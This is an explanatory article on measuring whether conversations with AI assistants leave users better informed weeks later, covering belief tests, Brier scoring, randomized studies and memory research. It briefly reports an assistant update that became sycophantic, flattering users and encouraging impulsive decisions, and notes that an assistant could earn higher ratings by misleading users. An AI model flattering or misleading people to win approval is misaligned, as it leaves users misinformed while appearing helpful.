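# Measuring whether a conversation with an AI assistant left the user better informed, weeks later

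## What it means for a conversation to leave someone better informed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language about medicines, taxes, the law and much else. Companies mostly judge the answers by how users rate them on the spot. Whether an answer left the user better informed is a separate question, and answering it requires asking the user days, weeks or months later what they believe. Education researchers, psychologists and people who run medical trials developed most of the methods for this long before chatbots existed. Researchers have only recently applied them to AI assistants, and the results are still limited.

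We can define "better informed" precisely as an increase in belief accuracy, which is how closely a person's stated beliefs, and their confidence in them, match the truth. Confidence matters because people act on it. For example, many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). Someone who is 90% sure of this will probably check the packet before also taking paracetamol tablets, while someone who is 55% sure may not. Someone who is 90% sure that it is false is in more danger than someone who admits to not knowing.

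### Five things that are easy to confuse

A conversation with an assistant about painkillers leaves someone better informed if, three weeks later, their beliefs about painkillers are more accurate than they would have been without it. Someone may be pleased with the conversation, feel that they now understand the subject, change their mind about something, or answer questions very well while the assistant is still open, but each of these can happen without the person becoming better informed.

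Satisfaction is the most obviously flawed measure of whether a user is better informed. An answer can please because it is quick, polite or flattering, or because it agrees with what the user already thought, whether or not it is true.

The feeling of being informed is harder to distrust, because it feels the same as actually being informed. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) describes a study in which 85 people, mostly students, used either a standard chatbot or one of three designs meant to make them think harder. They studied a concept until they felt they understood it. Users of the standard chatbot rated their own understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average, then scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their written answers. Users of one alternative design rated their understanding lower (4.32) and scored higher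 (2.36). With about twenty people per group, the differences in graded scores on that task could be chance. The differences were clearer on a harder task, a puzzle about coins and a balance scale, where the standard group averaged 1.40 out of 4 and a group that got guided hints did much better. The study took place in one sitting, so it shows a gap between felt and actual understanding but doesn't measure what people remembered later.

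Research on teaching found the same reversal well before chatbots. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* randomly assigned physics students to lectures or to active work in class on the same material. The active students learned more but felt they had learned less, so ranking the two methods by students' own reports would have favored the one that taught less.

A changed mind doesn't show that someone is better informed either, because people can move towards an error as easily as away from one. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people through two weeks of ordinary chatbot use. One of them relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed it to colleagues with complete confidence, until a colleague pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. The conversation had affected what this person believed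 without making them better informed. People can also become better informed without changing their minds, as when a user who half suspects, correctly, that a cold remedy contains paracetamol leaves the conversation sure of it.

How well people perform with an assistant can differ from how well they perform alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases of this. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse on a later exam without it. Experienced doctors who had used AI for months during colonoscopies found fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, when they worked without it. Maier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test unaided. Most practised with an assistant that gave complete solutions only on request,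 while a comparison group used no AI. Some of the assistant's users also got messages about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skills. They asked for fewer full solutions and did better on the test.

Arithmetic and colonoscopy are skills, so findings about them may not apply to knowledge of facts, such as facts about painkillers. Even so, a quiz that people take with the assistant open largely measures the assistant's performance.

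### How ratings shape an assistant

Developers use user approval to train assistants as well as to evaluate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this training technique, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers take a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and train it to respond to questions. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how well people would like any given answer. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

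People may judge answers by choosing the better of two, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or giving a mark from 1 to 5. Lambert points out that when people choose between two answers, the winner is often just better than the alternative, rather than correct. The people choosing are often paid workers who have no use for the answer themselves. This practice continues. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that such workers do to improve its models.

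RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This helps make answers accurate, but a reader may still skim a correct answer, misread it or forget it within a week.

Users can like a version of a model that its own maker judges bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, its training had given user approval more weight by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The small number of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began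 withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that the clicks had probably amplified it, so the case does not show that ratings alone make a model sycophantic.

More careful raters would not fully solve this, because a rating at the end of a conversation comes before the user has forgotten, checked or acted on anything. A user can give full marks to a clear explanation of the maximum daily dose and remember the wrong number three weeks later. The person with the out-of-date policy lowered their rating of that conversation only after a colleague corrected them.

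*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem with ratings. A user who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by misleading a buyer with exaggerated claims about a product. One remedy is to ask again later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did this after about two days and found that trust had fallen more often than it had risen. A later rating can reflect more of what happened after the conversation, but it is still an opinion, and someone who has believed a falsehood for three weeks without finding out will still rate the conversation highly.

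### The target is a comparison

Testing beliefs directly gets round that, but a test score alone does not answer the question either. Say that users judge seven out of ten statements about painkillers correctly, three weeks after asking an assistant about them. Some of them knew those seven things beforehand. Others have since read a leaflet or talked to a pharmacist. The quantity of interest is the difference that the conversation made:

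*effect of the conversation = belief accuracy some weeks after it − what belief accuracy would have been at that same time without it, or with a different conversation*

The term after the minus sign is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both having a conversation and not having it. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because people who ask about medicines may be more careful than people who don't, or more often in pain, and would score differently even without the conversation.

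Random assignment solves this problem for groups, but it can't show whether any particular user gained. The researcher uses chance to decide who gets what. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, education, prior knowledge, caution and even traits that nobody thought to record. One group's average score can therefore stand in for what the other group would have scored under the same conditions. If the groups' later scores differ by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is whatever the researcher varied.

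OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study of "study mode", a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem with hints and checks on their understanding. The study randomly assigned over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics to three groups. Two groups could use versions of study mode, and the third used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The analysis counted everyone offered study mode, however little they used it. This was sensible because students who choose to use a tool heavily differ from those who ignore it. In microeconomics, the study-mode groups scored roughly 15% higher. In neuroscience, the company could not detect a difference between the groups.

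These were early results from exams that came soon after the study sessions. OpenAI itself wrote that what matters is whether gains last, and announced a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. Axios reported on the announcement in *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* and described the existing evidence as a few studies that found gains in short-term recall but offered little insight into lasting effects.

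The study also illustrates how much the measured benefit depends on the comparison group. Its third group could learn from anything on the web. Study mode would probably have looked better compared with students who did nothing, but that result would have been less meaningful.

### An invented example, and what an effect size is

This example and its numbers are made up. A company runs version A of an assistant and is considering replacing it with version B. It wants to know which version leaves people better informed about over-the-counter painkillers. The participants are adults who ask the assistant about these painkillers and have agreed to take part. When a participant first asks about the subject, the company randomly assigns the conversation to A or B before either one answers. Participants do not know which version they got.

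Three weeks later, the company sends each participant the same ten statements, five true and five false, to judge without help from the assistant or any other source. The true statements include "Many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol", and the false ones include "Ibuprofen is gentler on the stomach than paracetamol". For each statement, participants give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is true. The crudest way to score these answers, which is good enough for a first look, is to count an answer as correct if it is above 50% for a true statement or below 50% for a false one.

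On that count, users of A average 6.4 correct statements and users of B average 6.8. At the end of the conversation, users had rated A 4.5 stars out of 5 and B 4.4, so the company would keep A if it went by the ratings.

Is a difference of 0.4 statements large? It depends on how much people differ from one another in the first place. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Here the SD is 2 statements. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the SD:

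(6.8 − 6.4) / 2 = 0.2 SD

If scores in each group follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 means that a random user of B would outscore a random user of A about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The groups overlap almost completely. On the coin puzzle of Eleftheriou and colleagues, users given guided hints outscored users of the standard chatbot by 1.14 SD, which corresponds to about 79 times in 100. But that test came straight after the task and used the same problem that the chatbot had helped with.

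Researchers like effect sizes because they allow comparisons between tests of different lengths and kinds, but they don't show which beliefs changed. An average gain of 0.4 statements means 40 more correct judgements per 100 users. B may prevent some poisonings if all 40 concern the maximum dose of paracetamol, but the gain matters very little if they concern the year ibuprofen first went on sale.

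### What the measurer has to decide

The company needs to make several choices before a figure like 0.2 SD means much. It should make them before seeing any results, and roughly in this order, because the early choices constrain the later ones.

1. Which beliefs count? Someone has to pick the facts, write the true and false statements, and settle on a score that takes confidence into account.
2. How long should the wait be? Three weeks is a choice, and a different delay could give a different winner.
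3. Should the test stick to what the conversation covered, or include new questions that a well-informed person could work out? Either way the company needs some means of keeping participants from looking up the answers.
4. What does the other group get? Comparing B with A tells the company which version to ship. It cannot tell whether either one beats a web search, or no conversation at all.
5. How many people must take part, given that the effect may be small and that some of them will never open the message three weeks later?
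6. Is a single experiment enough, or should the company follow users through months of ordinary use? Questions about painkillers are questions about health, so this is also a decision about what data to keep.
7. Could something measurable on the first day replace the three-week test? The star ratings in the example point the wrong way, but other early signals may do better.
8. What is the result for? Choosing between two finished versions is a modest use. Training an assistant to raise the score is a far more demanding one, since any flaw in the test then becomes something for the training to exploit.

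## Writing a test of what people believe

The company in the painkiller example has to start with statements that a sceptical pharmacist would not dispute. "The usual UK limit for an adult is eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours" works because anyone can check it against a packet. "Paracetamol is safe" doesn't, because whether it is true depends on the dose and the person.

### Choosing the statements

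Each statement should make only one claim. Someone who rejects "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation and is safe throughout pregnancy" may know about the risk in pregnancy, or may wrongly believe that ibuprofen doesn't reduce inflammation. If the answer depends on a country or a date, the statement should include it. The false statements should be mistakes that people make, because a falsehood that nobody believes leaves the assistant nothing to correct.

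It helps to try the questions out before the real study. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a trial of 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People got 47% right on average, but the figure for individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. If 95% of people already judge a statement correctly, an assistant can hardly improve on that. But if every easy statement is dropped, the score no longer shows how much users know about the subject. This is acceptable for a company that only wants to compare two versions of an assistant.

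About half of the statements should be false. If all ten were true, a user who believed everything would get full marks. Even then, as *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* points out, someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing. With five true and five false statements, both would get 5 out of 10. Their average belief across all ten statements tells them apart, because it is 100% for one and 0% for the other. Participants should not know the ratio of true to false statements, or some will adjust their last few answers to match it.

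### One list for everyone, or questions from each conversation

With a fixed list, everyone judges the same statements, so the groups are easy to compare and the company has to check the answers only once. But most of the list may be unrelated to what a given user asked. Suppose someone only wanted to know whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets, and one statement in ten is about that. If the conversation raises their belief in that true statement by 30 percentage points and changes nothing else, their average accuracy improves by only 3 points.

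The company could instead write statements from each user's own conversation. That would measure the full 30-point change but make groups harder to compare. People who had no conversation would have no statements to be tested on. If A and B discuss different things, their users take different tests, and B could look better just because it stuck to easy facts. If a language model writes both the statements and the answer key from the transcript, the key may also repeat the assistant's errors, and users who learned those errors would be marked correct.

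Keeping one list but counting only the statements that each conversation happened to cover does not work, even in a randomized study. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that chance decides which chatbot people talk to, but what comes up also depends on the people. For example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who both get a deliberately rude chatbot will have different conversations with it. Likewise, people who ask several follow-up questions about painkillers will cover more facts, and they may be the same people who would have read the leaflet anyway.

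A reasonable compromise is to choose the test statements using only the user's first message, which the user writes before being randomly assigned to version A or B. For a message about blood pressure tablets, the test could draw six statements about drug interactions and four general ones from a bank that pharmacists have already checked. The same rule then applies to both groups. The company should keep statements that a version failed to cover, because omitting an important warning is one way an assistant can fail to inform people.

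At the other extreme, a study can follow a single claim. In the experiments of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated their belief in the conspiracy theory under discussion from 0 to 100. They did so before the conversation, right after it, and again after the researchers had told them what the experiment was about. This method is sensitive to changes in one belief but doesn't measure the person's other beliefs, so three of the experiments added a general questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs.

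### Scoring a stated probability

When participants give each statement a probability of being true, the standard way to mark the answers is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one statement it is

*Brier score = (p − t)²*

where *p* is the stated probability as a fraction, and *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A person's score on the whole test is the average over all statements.

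| Stated probability | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Counting correct answers misses many changes in confidence. A user who goes from 55% to 90% sure that many cold remedies contain paracetamol is counted as correct both times, but their Brier score for that statement improves from 0.20 to 0.01.

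The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Say that someone thinks a statement has probability *q* of being true, but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The last term doesn't depend on what participants report, so they do best by reporting exactly what they believe, which makes the first term zero. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, participants would do better by exaggerating. Someone who is 70% sure would expect to lose 0.42 by answering 70% but only 0.30 by answering 100%. Researchers can tell participants, truthfully, that honest answers get the best scores on average, without explaining the algebra.

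### Telling learning from doubt

A second score, discernment, shows whether people can tell true statements from false ones:

*discernment = average belief in true statements − average belief in false statements*

Suppose a version of the assistant keeps warning users that sources disagree and nothing is certain. Average belief in the false statements falls from 50 to 35, and average belief in the true statements falls from 70 to 55. Discernment is 20 both before the conversation (70 − 50) and afterwards (55 − 35), because users' belief in true and false statements has fallen equally. If the test included only false statements, this result would look like a success.

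The Brier score alone could mislead the company here. If every user gave exactly those average answers on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the Brier score would improve slightly, from 0.170 to 0.163, because users had started out believing too much. If eight in ten statements were true, the same change in beliefs would worsen the score from 0.122 to 0.187. Whether spreading doubt looks helpful can therefore depend on the mix of statements, which is a good reason to report both scores.

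Discernment scores also have a weakness, because they depend on how people use the rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate this in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. Higham moved from Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is typical, and re-marked a batch of essays lower without thinking any worse of them. The researchers then modelled people who rate news stories from 1 to 7 and are all equally good at telling true from false. The difference between the average ratings for true and false stories was 0.997 points if people spread their answers over the whole scale, and 2.180 if they mostly chose 1 or 7.

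Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If someone rates two true statements 60 and 90, and two false ones 30 and 70, the true statement has the higher rating in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In the model, differences in how people used the scale hardly changed the AUC.

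However, the AUC ignores confidence. Someone who gives every true statement 51% and every false one 49% gets a perfect AUC of 1, but would still be too unsure to choose a painkiller safely. The criticism also applies most strongly to vague scales that run from "disagree" to "agree". On a probability scale, moving from 60% to 95% is a claim that can be right or wrong. For the painkiller test, I would make the Brier score the main result and use discernment and the AUC to understand where a change came from.

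### Calibration, and asking people to explain

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated group gives each of a hundred statements an 80% chance of being true, about eighty of them will be true. Checking this takes many answers at each level of confidence. Ten statements are far too few to judge one person, so researchers pool the answers of a whole group.

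A cruder check is to compare average confidence with average accuracy. On the 30 questions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people were 64.3% confident on average and 47% correct, so they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points. The researchers had looked for questions that people would get wrong, so this gap doesn't show how overconfident people are in general. Someone can also be perfectly calibrated without showing any knowledge, by answering 50% to every statement on a test where half the statements are true.

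True-or-false statements also let people recognize an answer they could not have produced themselves. To test understanding, the company can ask an open question, such as "Why might it be dangerous to take a cold remedy together with paracetamol tablets?" Markers could give one point for saying that the remedy may also contain paracetamol and one for saying that the doses add up, and take one off for a false claim. They should not know which version of the assistant each person used.

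### The UK study of political knowledge

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and their collaborators ran this kind of test with 2,858 people in Britain to find out whether chatbots misinform voters (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Their survey after the 2024 general election suggested that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information.

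In the first trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Each person was then randomly assigned two of the four topics to research, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine without AI features. Afterwards they rated the statements again. The two topics a person had not researched served as a control. If ratings on those had changed just as much, the cause would have been something like seeing the statements twice.

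Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, and both changes were larger on the topics people had researched. The extra improvement in telling true from false on those topics was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (not points on the seven-point scale), with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The improvement was nearly the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, with an estimated difference of 0.02 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

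Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search were equally good, which is a little stronger than their data support. They decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. To show that the two methods are practically equal, their interval for the difference would have to fit inside that range, but they note that it contains the whole range. Chatbots could have been better by as much as half of the average gain, or worse by about a third of it. The seven-point scale adds some uncertainty of the kind Higham and colleagues describe, because people who have just spent time on a topic may feel entitled to choose the ends of the scale.

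A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared the normal GPT-4o with versions that had instructions to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for one side. Again there was no clear difference in what people came to believe. But the instructions for the persuasive version told it to use only accurate information, so the result says little about a chatbot that deceives people. (Much larger trials have studied persuasion directly.)

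For anyone interested in lasting knowledge, the study's biggest limitation is that participants rated the statements again straight after their research, while the answers were still fresh. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, leaves long-term effects to future research.

*AI chatbots and political learning*, an American study by Taylor and Richey, reached similar conclusions. They ran two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google or nothing. ChatGPT users learned more than people without any help and about as much as Google users, but they understood the material they had researched better than Google users did. But Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports on a study in which web searching led to deeper knowledge than chatbot summaries.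 Whether knowledge counts as "deeper" or "better understood" depends heavily on the questions asked, so these results are hard to compare without seeing the tests.

### Studies that measured confidence as well

People's confidence in their understanding can change without a matching change in their knowledge. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations about politics between 152 people in the United States and India and a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Before and after each conversation, participants took a quiz on the issue and rated their confidence in their understanding of it. Their confidence rose more when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text, but their knowledge did not clearly do the same. The only statistically significant link between explanation and knowledge was negative, and it was an indirect link through how much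 thinking people showed in their own messages.

Furniturewala and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, because they did not vary the amount of explanation at random. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the study had no control group. The chatbot's instructions also included the quiz questions as a list of "key concepts" to discuss, though it was not supposed to reveal the list, so a good score partly reflects coaching on the right topics. People rated their confidence once for the whole issue rather than for each question, so their calibration can't be calculated. Like the British study, this one measured only short-term changes.

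In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher followed up with participants after about a week. They built a chatbot that answered questions from California's official voter guide. In October 2024, a few weeks before the state voted on several ballot measures, they randomly gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about one measure, with the chatbot or guide open on the same page, and rated their certainty about each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers based the questions on the guide but avoided its exact wording so people could not find the answers with a text search.

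On basic questions, the two groups did equally well. On questions about details deeper in the guide, people who read it got 75.7% right and chatbot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. Chatbot users were also 13.6 points less likely to be certain of a wrong answer to these questions, which Ash and colleagues treat as a drop in overconfidence. This is weak evidence that the chatbot made people better judges of what they knew, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to be certain of one, and the two drops were almost the same size.

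About a week later, 1,169 of the participants answered three more questions from the same pool, without the chatbot or the guide. Both groups got about 66% right. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and the groups did not differ in misplaced confidence either.

The first quiz was open-book, so people may never have learned those answers, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot's benefit faded within a week. Nor does it mean that the chatbot taught people nothing. Both groups had a good source of information, and neither took a quiz before using it, so the study can't show how much either group learned. It does show that people can have a clear advantage with the chatbot open and no detectable advantage without it.

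Ash and colleagues also let people pursue their own questions. At the start, participants wrote down one to three things that would help them decide how to vote, which kept the questions relevant to each voter. Later, they could look for the answers. Chatbot users spent about 45 seconds searching and guide readers about 25, but the chatbot users were no more likely to say that they had found an answer. The study relied on these self-reports; marking the answers for accuracy would have taken far more work.

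In the follow-up, participants also explained in writing how they planned to vote and why. GPT-4 marked the explanations from 1 to 10, and the groups again did about equally well. To check the marking, two people independently scored 90 of the explanations. Their scores correlated at 0.77 with each other, and at 0.71 and 0.62 with GPT-4's, which is decent agreement (a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking). But GPT-4's instructions were to judge how strong, persuasive and clear each explanation was and whether it used relevant evidence, not whether that evidence was true. A marker with those instructions could give a high score to a well-written explanation that was factually wrong, so a test of belief accuracy needs a list of facts to mark against.

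### When answers don't reflect beliefs

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this tendency with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly showed people either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its opposite. If people answered according to their beliefs, the share accepting the original should match the share rejecting the opposite. On most questions the two shares differed, and in some cases the original wording overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points. The problem also appeared when people gave probabilities and when they could earn money for accurate answers.

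The remedy is to use both wordings and average the results. Suppose 40% of users accept "Ibuprofen is gentler on the stomach than paracetamol", but only 20% reject "Ibuprofen is not gentler on the stomach than paracetamol". The best estimate is that 30% hold the false belief and that a habit of agreeing shifted each result by 10 points, in opposite directions. This assumes the habit is equally strong for both wordings. A test with equal numbers of true and false statements also gives some protection, because someone who agrees with everything raises both averages in the discernment formula.

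Part of the problem may be respondents who don't read the questions carefully. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examined the work of Hill and Roberts and traced one relationship they had found to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Questions designed to catch such people did not fully solve the problem. A company that sends users a test three weeks after a conversation should expect some of them to click through it as fast as possible.

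People may also answer as supporters of a political party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, offered Americans small payments for answering factual questions correctly and for admitting that they did not know. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. Across similar experiments in the United States, the average reduction is smaller, at about a quarter. However, paying for correct answers in a test that people take at home gives them a reason to look those answers up.

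Others try to please the researcher. Someone who talks to a chatbot about one conspiracy theory and then immediately rates their belief in it can easily guess what the study is about, and may report the change they think the researcher wants to see. Statements on other subjects help hide the test's purpose. Comparing two versions of the assistant also helps, because users who don't know which version they had will feel much the same pressure in both groups. In one of the conspiracy experiments, participants also wrote a social media post about their view before and after the conversation. Posts are harder to score than slider ratings, but they show what people choose to say in their own words.

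### Who decides what is true

Every score depends on the answer key, and even careful researchers can get that wrong. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from reports by reputable think tanks with different political leanings. One of these statements was "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables". That is roughly right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole, most of which comes from oil and gas. The researchers marked as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, but some researchers have claimed that, whether or not they were right. They marked as true the statement that most studies find non-EU migration to be a net cost to the British economy, though the answer depends on which years, costs and benefits a study includes.

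A well-informed person would lose marks on statements like these. Both groups were scored with the same answer key, so its errors probably did more to obscure any difference between the groups than to favor one of them. The errors could still have favored one group if, for example, chatbots tended to correct the claim about energy and people using search engines tended to find the think tank's report.

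The quiz in *Learning Through Dialogue* has similar problems. One question is about initiatives in the "2024 midterm elections", but 2024 was a presidential election year. Another is about which topic is predicted to be a significant factor for voters; climate change counts as a correct answer, but healthcare and taxes do not.

Ash and colleagues had an official guide to rely on, but it includes arguments from both sides. On a question about how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities, they score the supporters' claim that it boosts spending and jobs as correct, and the opponents' claim that higher costs hurt small businesses as wrong. But on another question in the same set, they accept the answer that the measure would probably reduce local businesses' profits.

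The company that makes an assistant shouldn't write the answer key alone, since it has an interest in the result and may rely on the same sources as its model. For painkillers, independent pharmacists could check every statement against current official guidance. For political subjects, people with opposing views should check the key separately. The checkers should record a source and a date for each answer and finish before anyone sees the results. If they can't agree on a statement after rewriting it, it should be left out of the main score.

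On contested subjects, a test can still check whether people know what a particular source says. "According to the official analysis, the measure would change the number of jobs by less than a quarter of 1%" has a clear answer even if the analysis is wrong. A test can also check whether people can name the best evidence on each side, or know how far experts agree. None of this shows that someone has reached the right conclusion, because a person can describe the expert consensus accurately and still reject it.

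A test can also ask for forecasts, such as the probability that net migration to the UK will be lower next year, and researchers can mark them with the Brier score once the figures come out. This means waiting for the outcome, and luck affects the score, so a single forecast is very weak evidence of how well informed someone is.

Opinions need a separate measure. Luettgau and colleagues also asked about opinions, using statements such as whether prison sentences should be harsher. Doing research moved people towards progressive views by similar amounts whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Such questions have no answer key, so the shift can't be counted as learning or as being misled. If a knowledge test included statements of this kind, the political views of whoever wrote the key would determine which assistant scored higher.

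## Choosing the delay and measuring what is remembered

Once the statements and the answer key are ready, the company has to decide when to send the test. The three-week delay in the painkiller example was arbitrary. Psychologists have studied forgetting for almost 150 years, and their results help in choosing a delay. They have also found that the form of a test, and any earlier test, can change how much people seem to remember.

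### How memory fades

Around 1880, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting. He memorized rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, then memorized them again and worked out how much time he had saved. If a list took 25 readings the first time and 20 the second, the saving was 20%. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, with Dros as the only subject. Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of eight rows each.

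| Delay | Saving, Ebbinghaus | Saving, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus lost more in the first hour than in the rest of the month. Two simple formulas could describe a decline like this. In an exponential curve, the same share of what is left disappears every day. In a power curve, the same share disappears every time the delay doubles, so forgetting keeps slowing down. With *t* in days, they are

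*exponential: S(t) = S₀ · e^(−kt)*

*power: S(t) = a · t^(−b)*

We can fit both to Ebbinghaus's savings after one day (0.337) and six days (0.254), then see what they give for day 31.

For the exponential, *k* = ln(0.337/0.254)/5 ≈ 0.0566, so the saving shrinks by about 5.5% a day. After 25 more days it should be 0.254 × e^(−0.0566 × 25) ≈ 0.06.

For the power curve, *a* = 0.337 and *b* = ln(0.337/0.254)/ln 6 ≈ 0.158, so the saving falls by about 10% each time the delay doubles. On day 31 the saving should be 0.337 × 31^(−0.158) ≈ 0.20.

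The real figure was 0.21, so the power curve's prediction was nearly right and the exponential's was far too low. Murre and Dros fitted curves to the data from all the delays for Ebbinghaus, Dros and two people in an earlier German replication. A single exponential fitted much worse than the power curve for all four people, but a sum of two exponentials, one fast and one slow, fitted about as well.

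The four people differed a lot after a month, with savings of 21%, 26%, 20% and 4%. The 4% is Dros's, and correcting for the gradual increase in his learning times during the experiment raises it only to about 14%. The savings after a day or two also tended to lie above a smooth curve, possibly because of sleep.

Averaging can produce a power curve even when no individual memory follows one. If people forget some facts within days and remember others for months, the average score drops quickly at first and slowly later. A company averaging the scores of thousands of users should expect this mixture of fast and slow forgetting.

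The rates themselves don't carry over to facts about painkillers, so the company will have to measure how quickly its own users forget. A saving of 21% doesn't mean that someone can answer 21% of questions, and facts about medicines, unlike nonsense syllables, have meaning. People also remember some parts of a text better than others. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* cites an experiment in which people remembered the main character of a passage best, then the gist of its sentences, and the exact wording worst. The shape of the curve can differ too. According to *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, very thoroughly learned material sometimes fades in a straight line.

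### Recall and recognition

How much people remember also depends on how they are asked. In free recall, they write down whatever they can in response to a prompt such as "Tell us what you know about taking paracetamol safely". In cued recall, they answer a question about a particular fact, such as "How many 500 mg tablets may an adult take in 24 hours?" In recognition, they see the answer and either pick it out or judge whether it is true, as with the true-or-false statements in the painkiller test.

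Recognition is usually easiest, partly because people can guess. Someone who knows nothing will guess right on about half of true-or-false statements and a fifth of questions with five options.

The test format can change the size of an effect as well as the scores. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). People reviewed the facts at different times and later took a recall test and then a multiple-choice recognition test on them. Compared with reviewing the facts straight away, the best-timed review improved recall by 64% and recognition by 26%. When the final test came a week after the review, the gains were only 10% and 1%. Most people could presumably still recognize the right answer after a week, so a better schedule had little room to improve their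 scores on the multiple-choice test.

Recall is also closer to some of the situations in which people need the knowledge. Someone who agrees, when asked, that cold remedies often contain paracetamol may still not think of it when reaching for the tablets at night. The painkiller test would benefit from two or three cued-recall questions, which would need to come before the statements so that the statements don't give the answers away.

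### Why results on the day mislead

A good score straight after studying is weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review decades of experiments on this in *Learning Versus Performance*. They use "performance" for what people can do during or just after practice, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that shows up later or in new situations.

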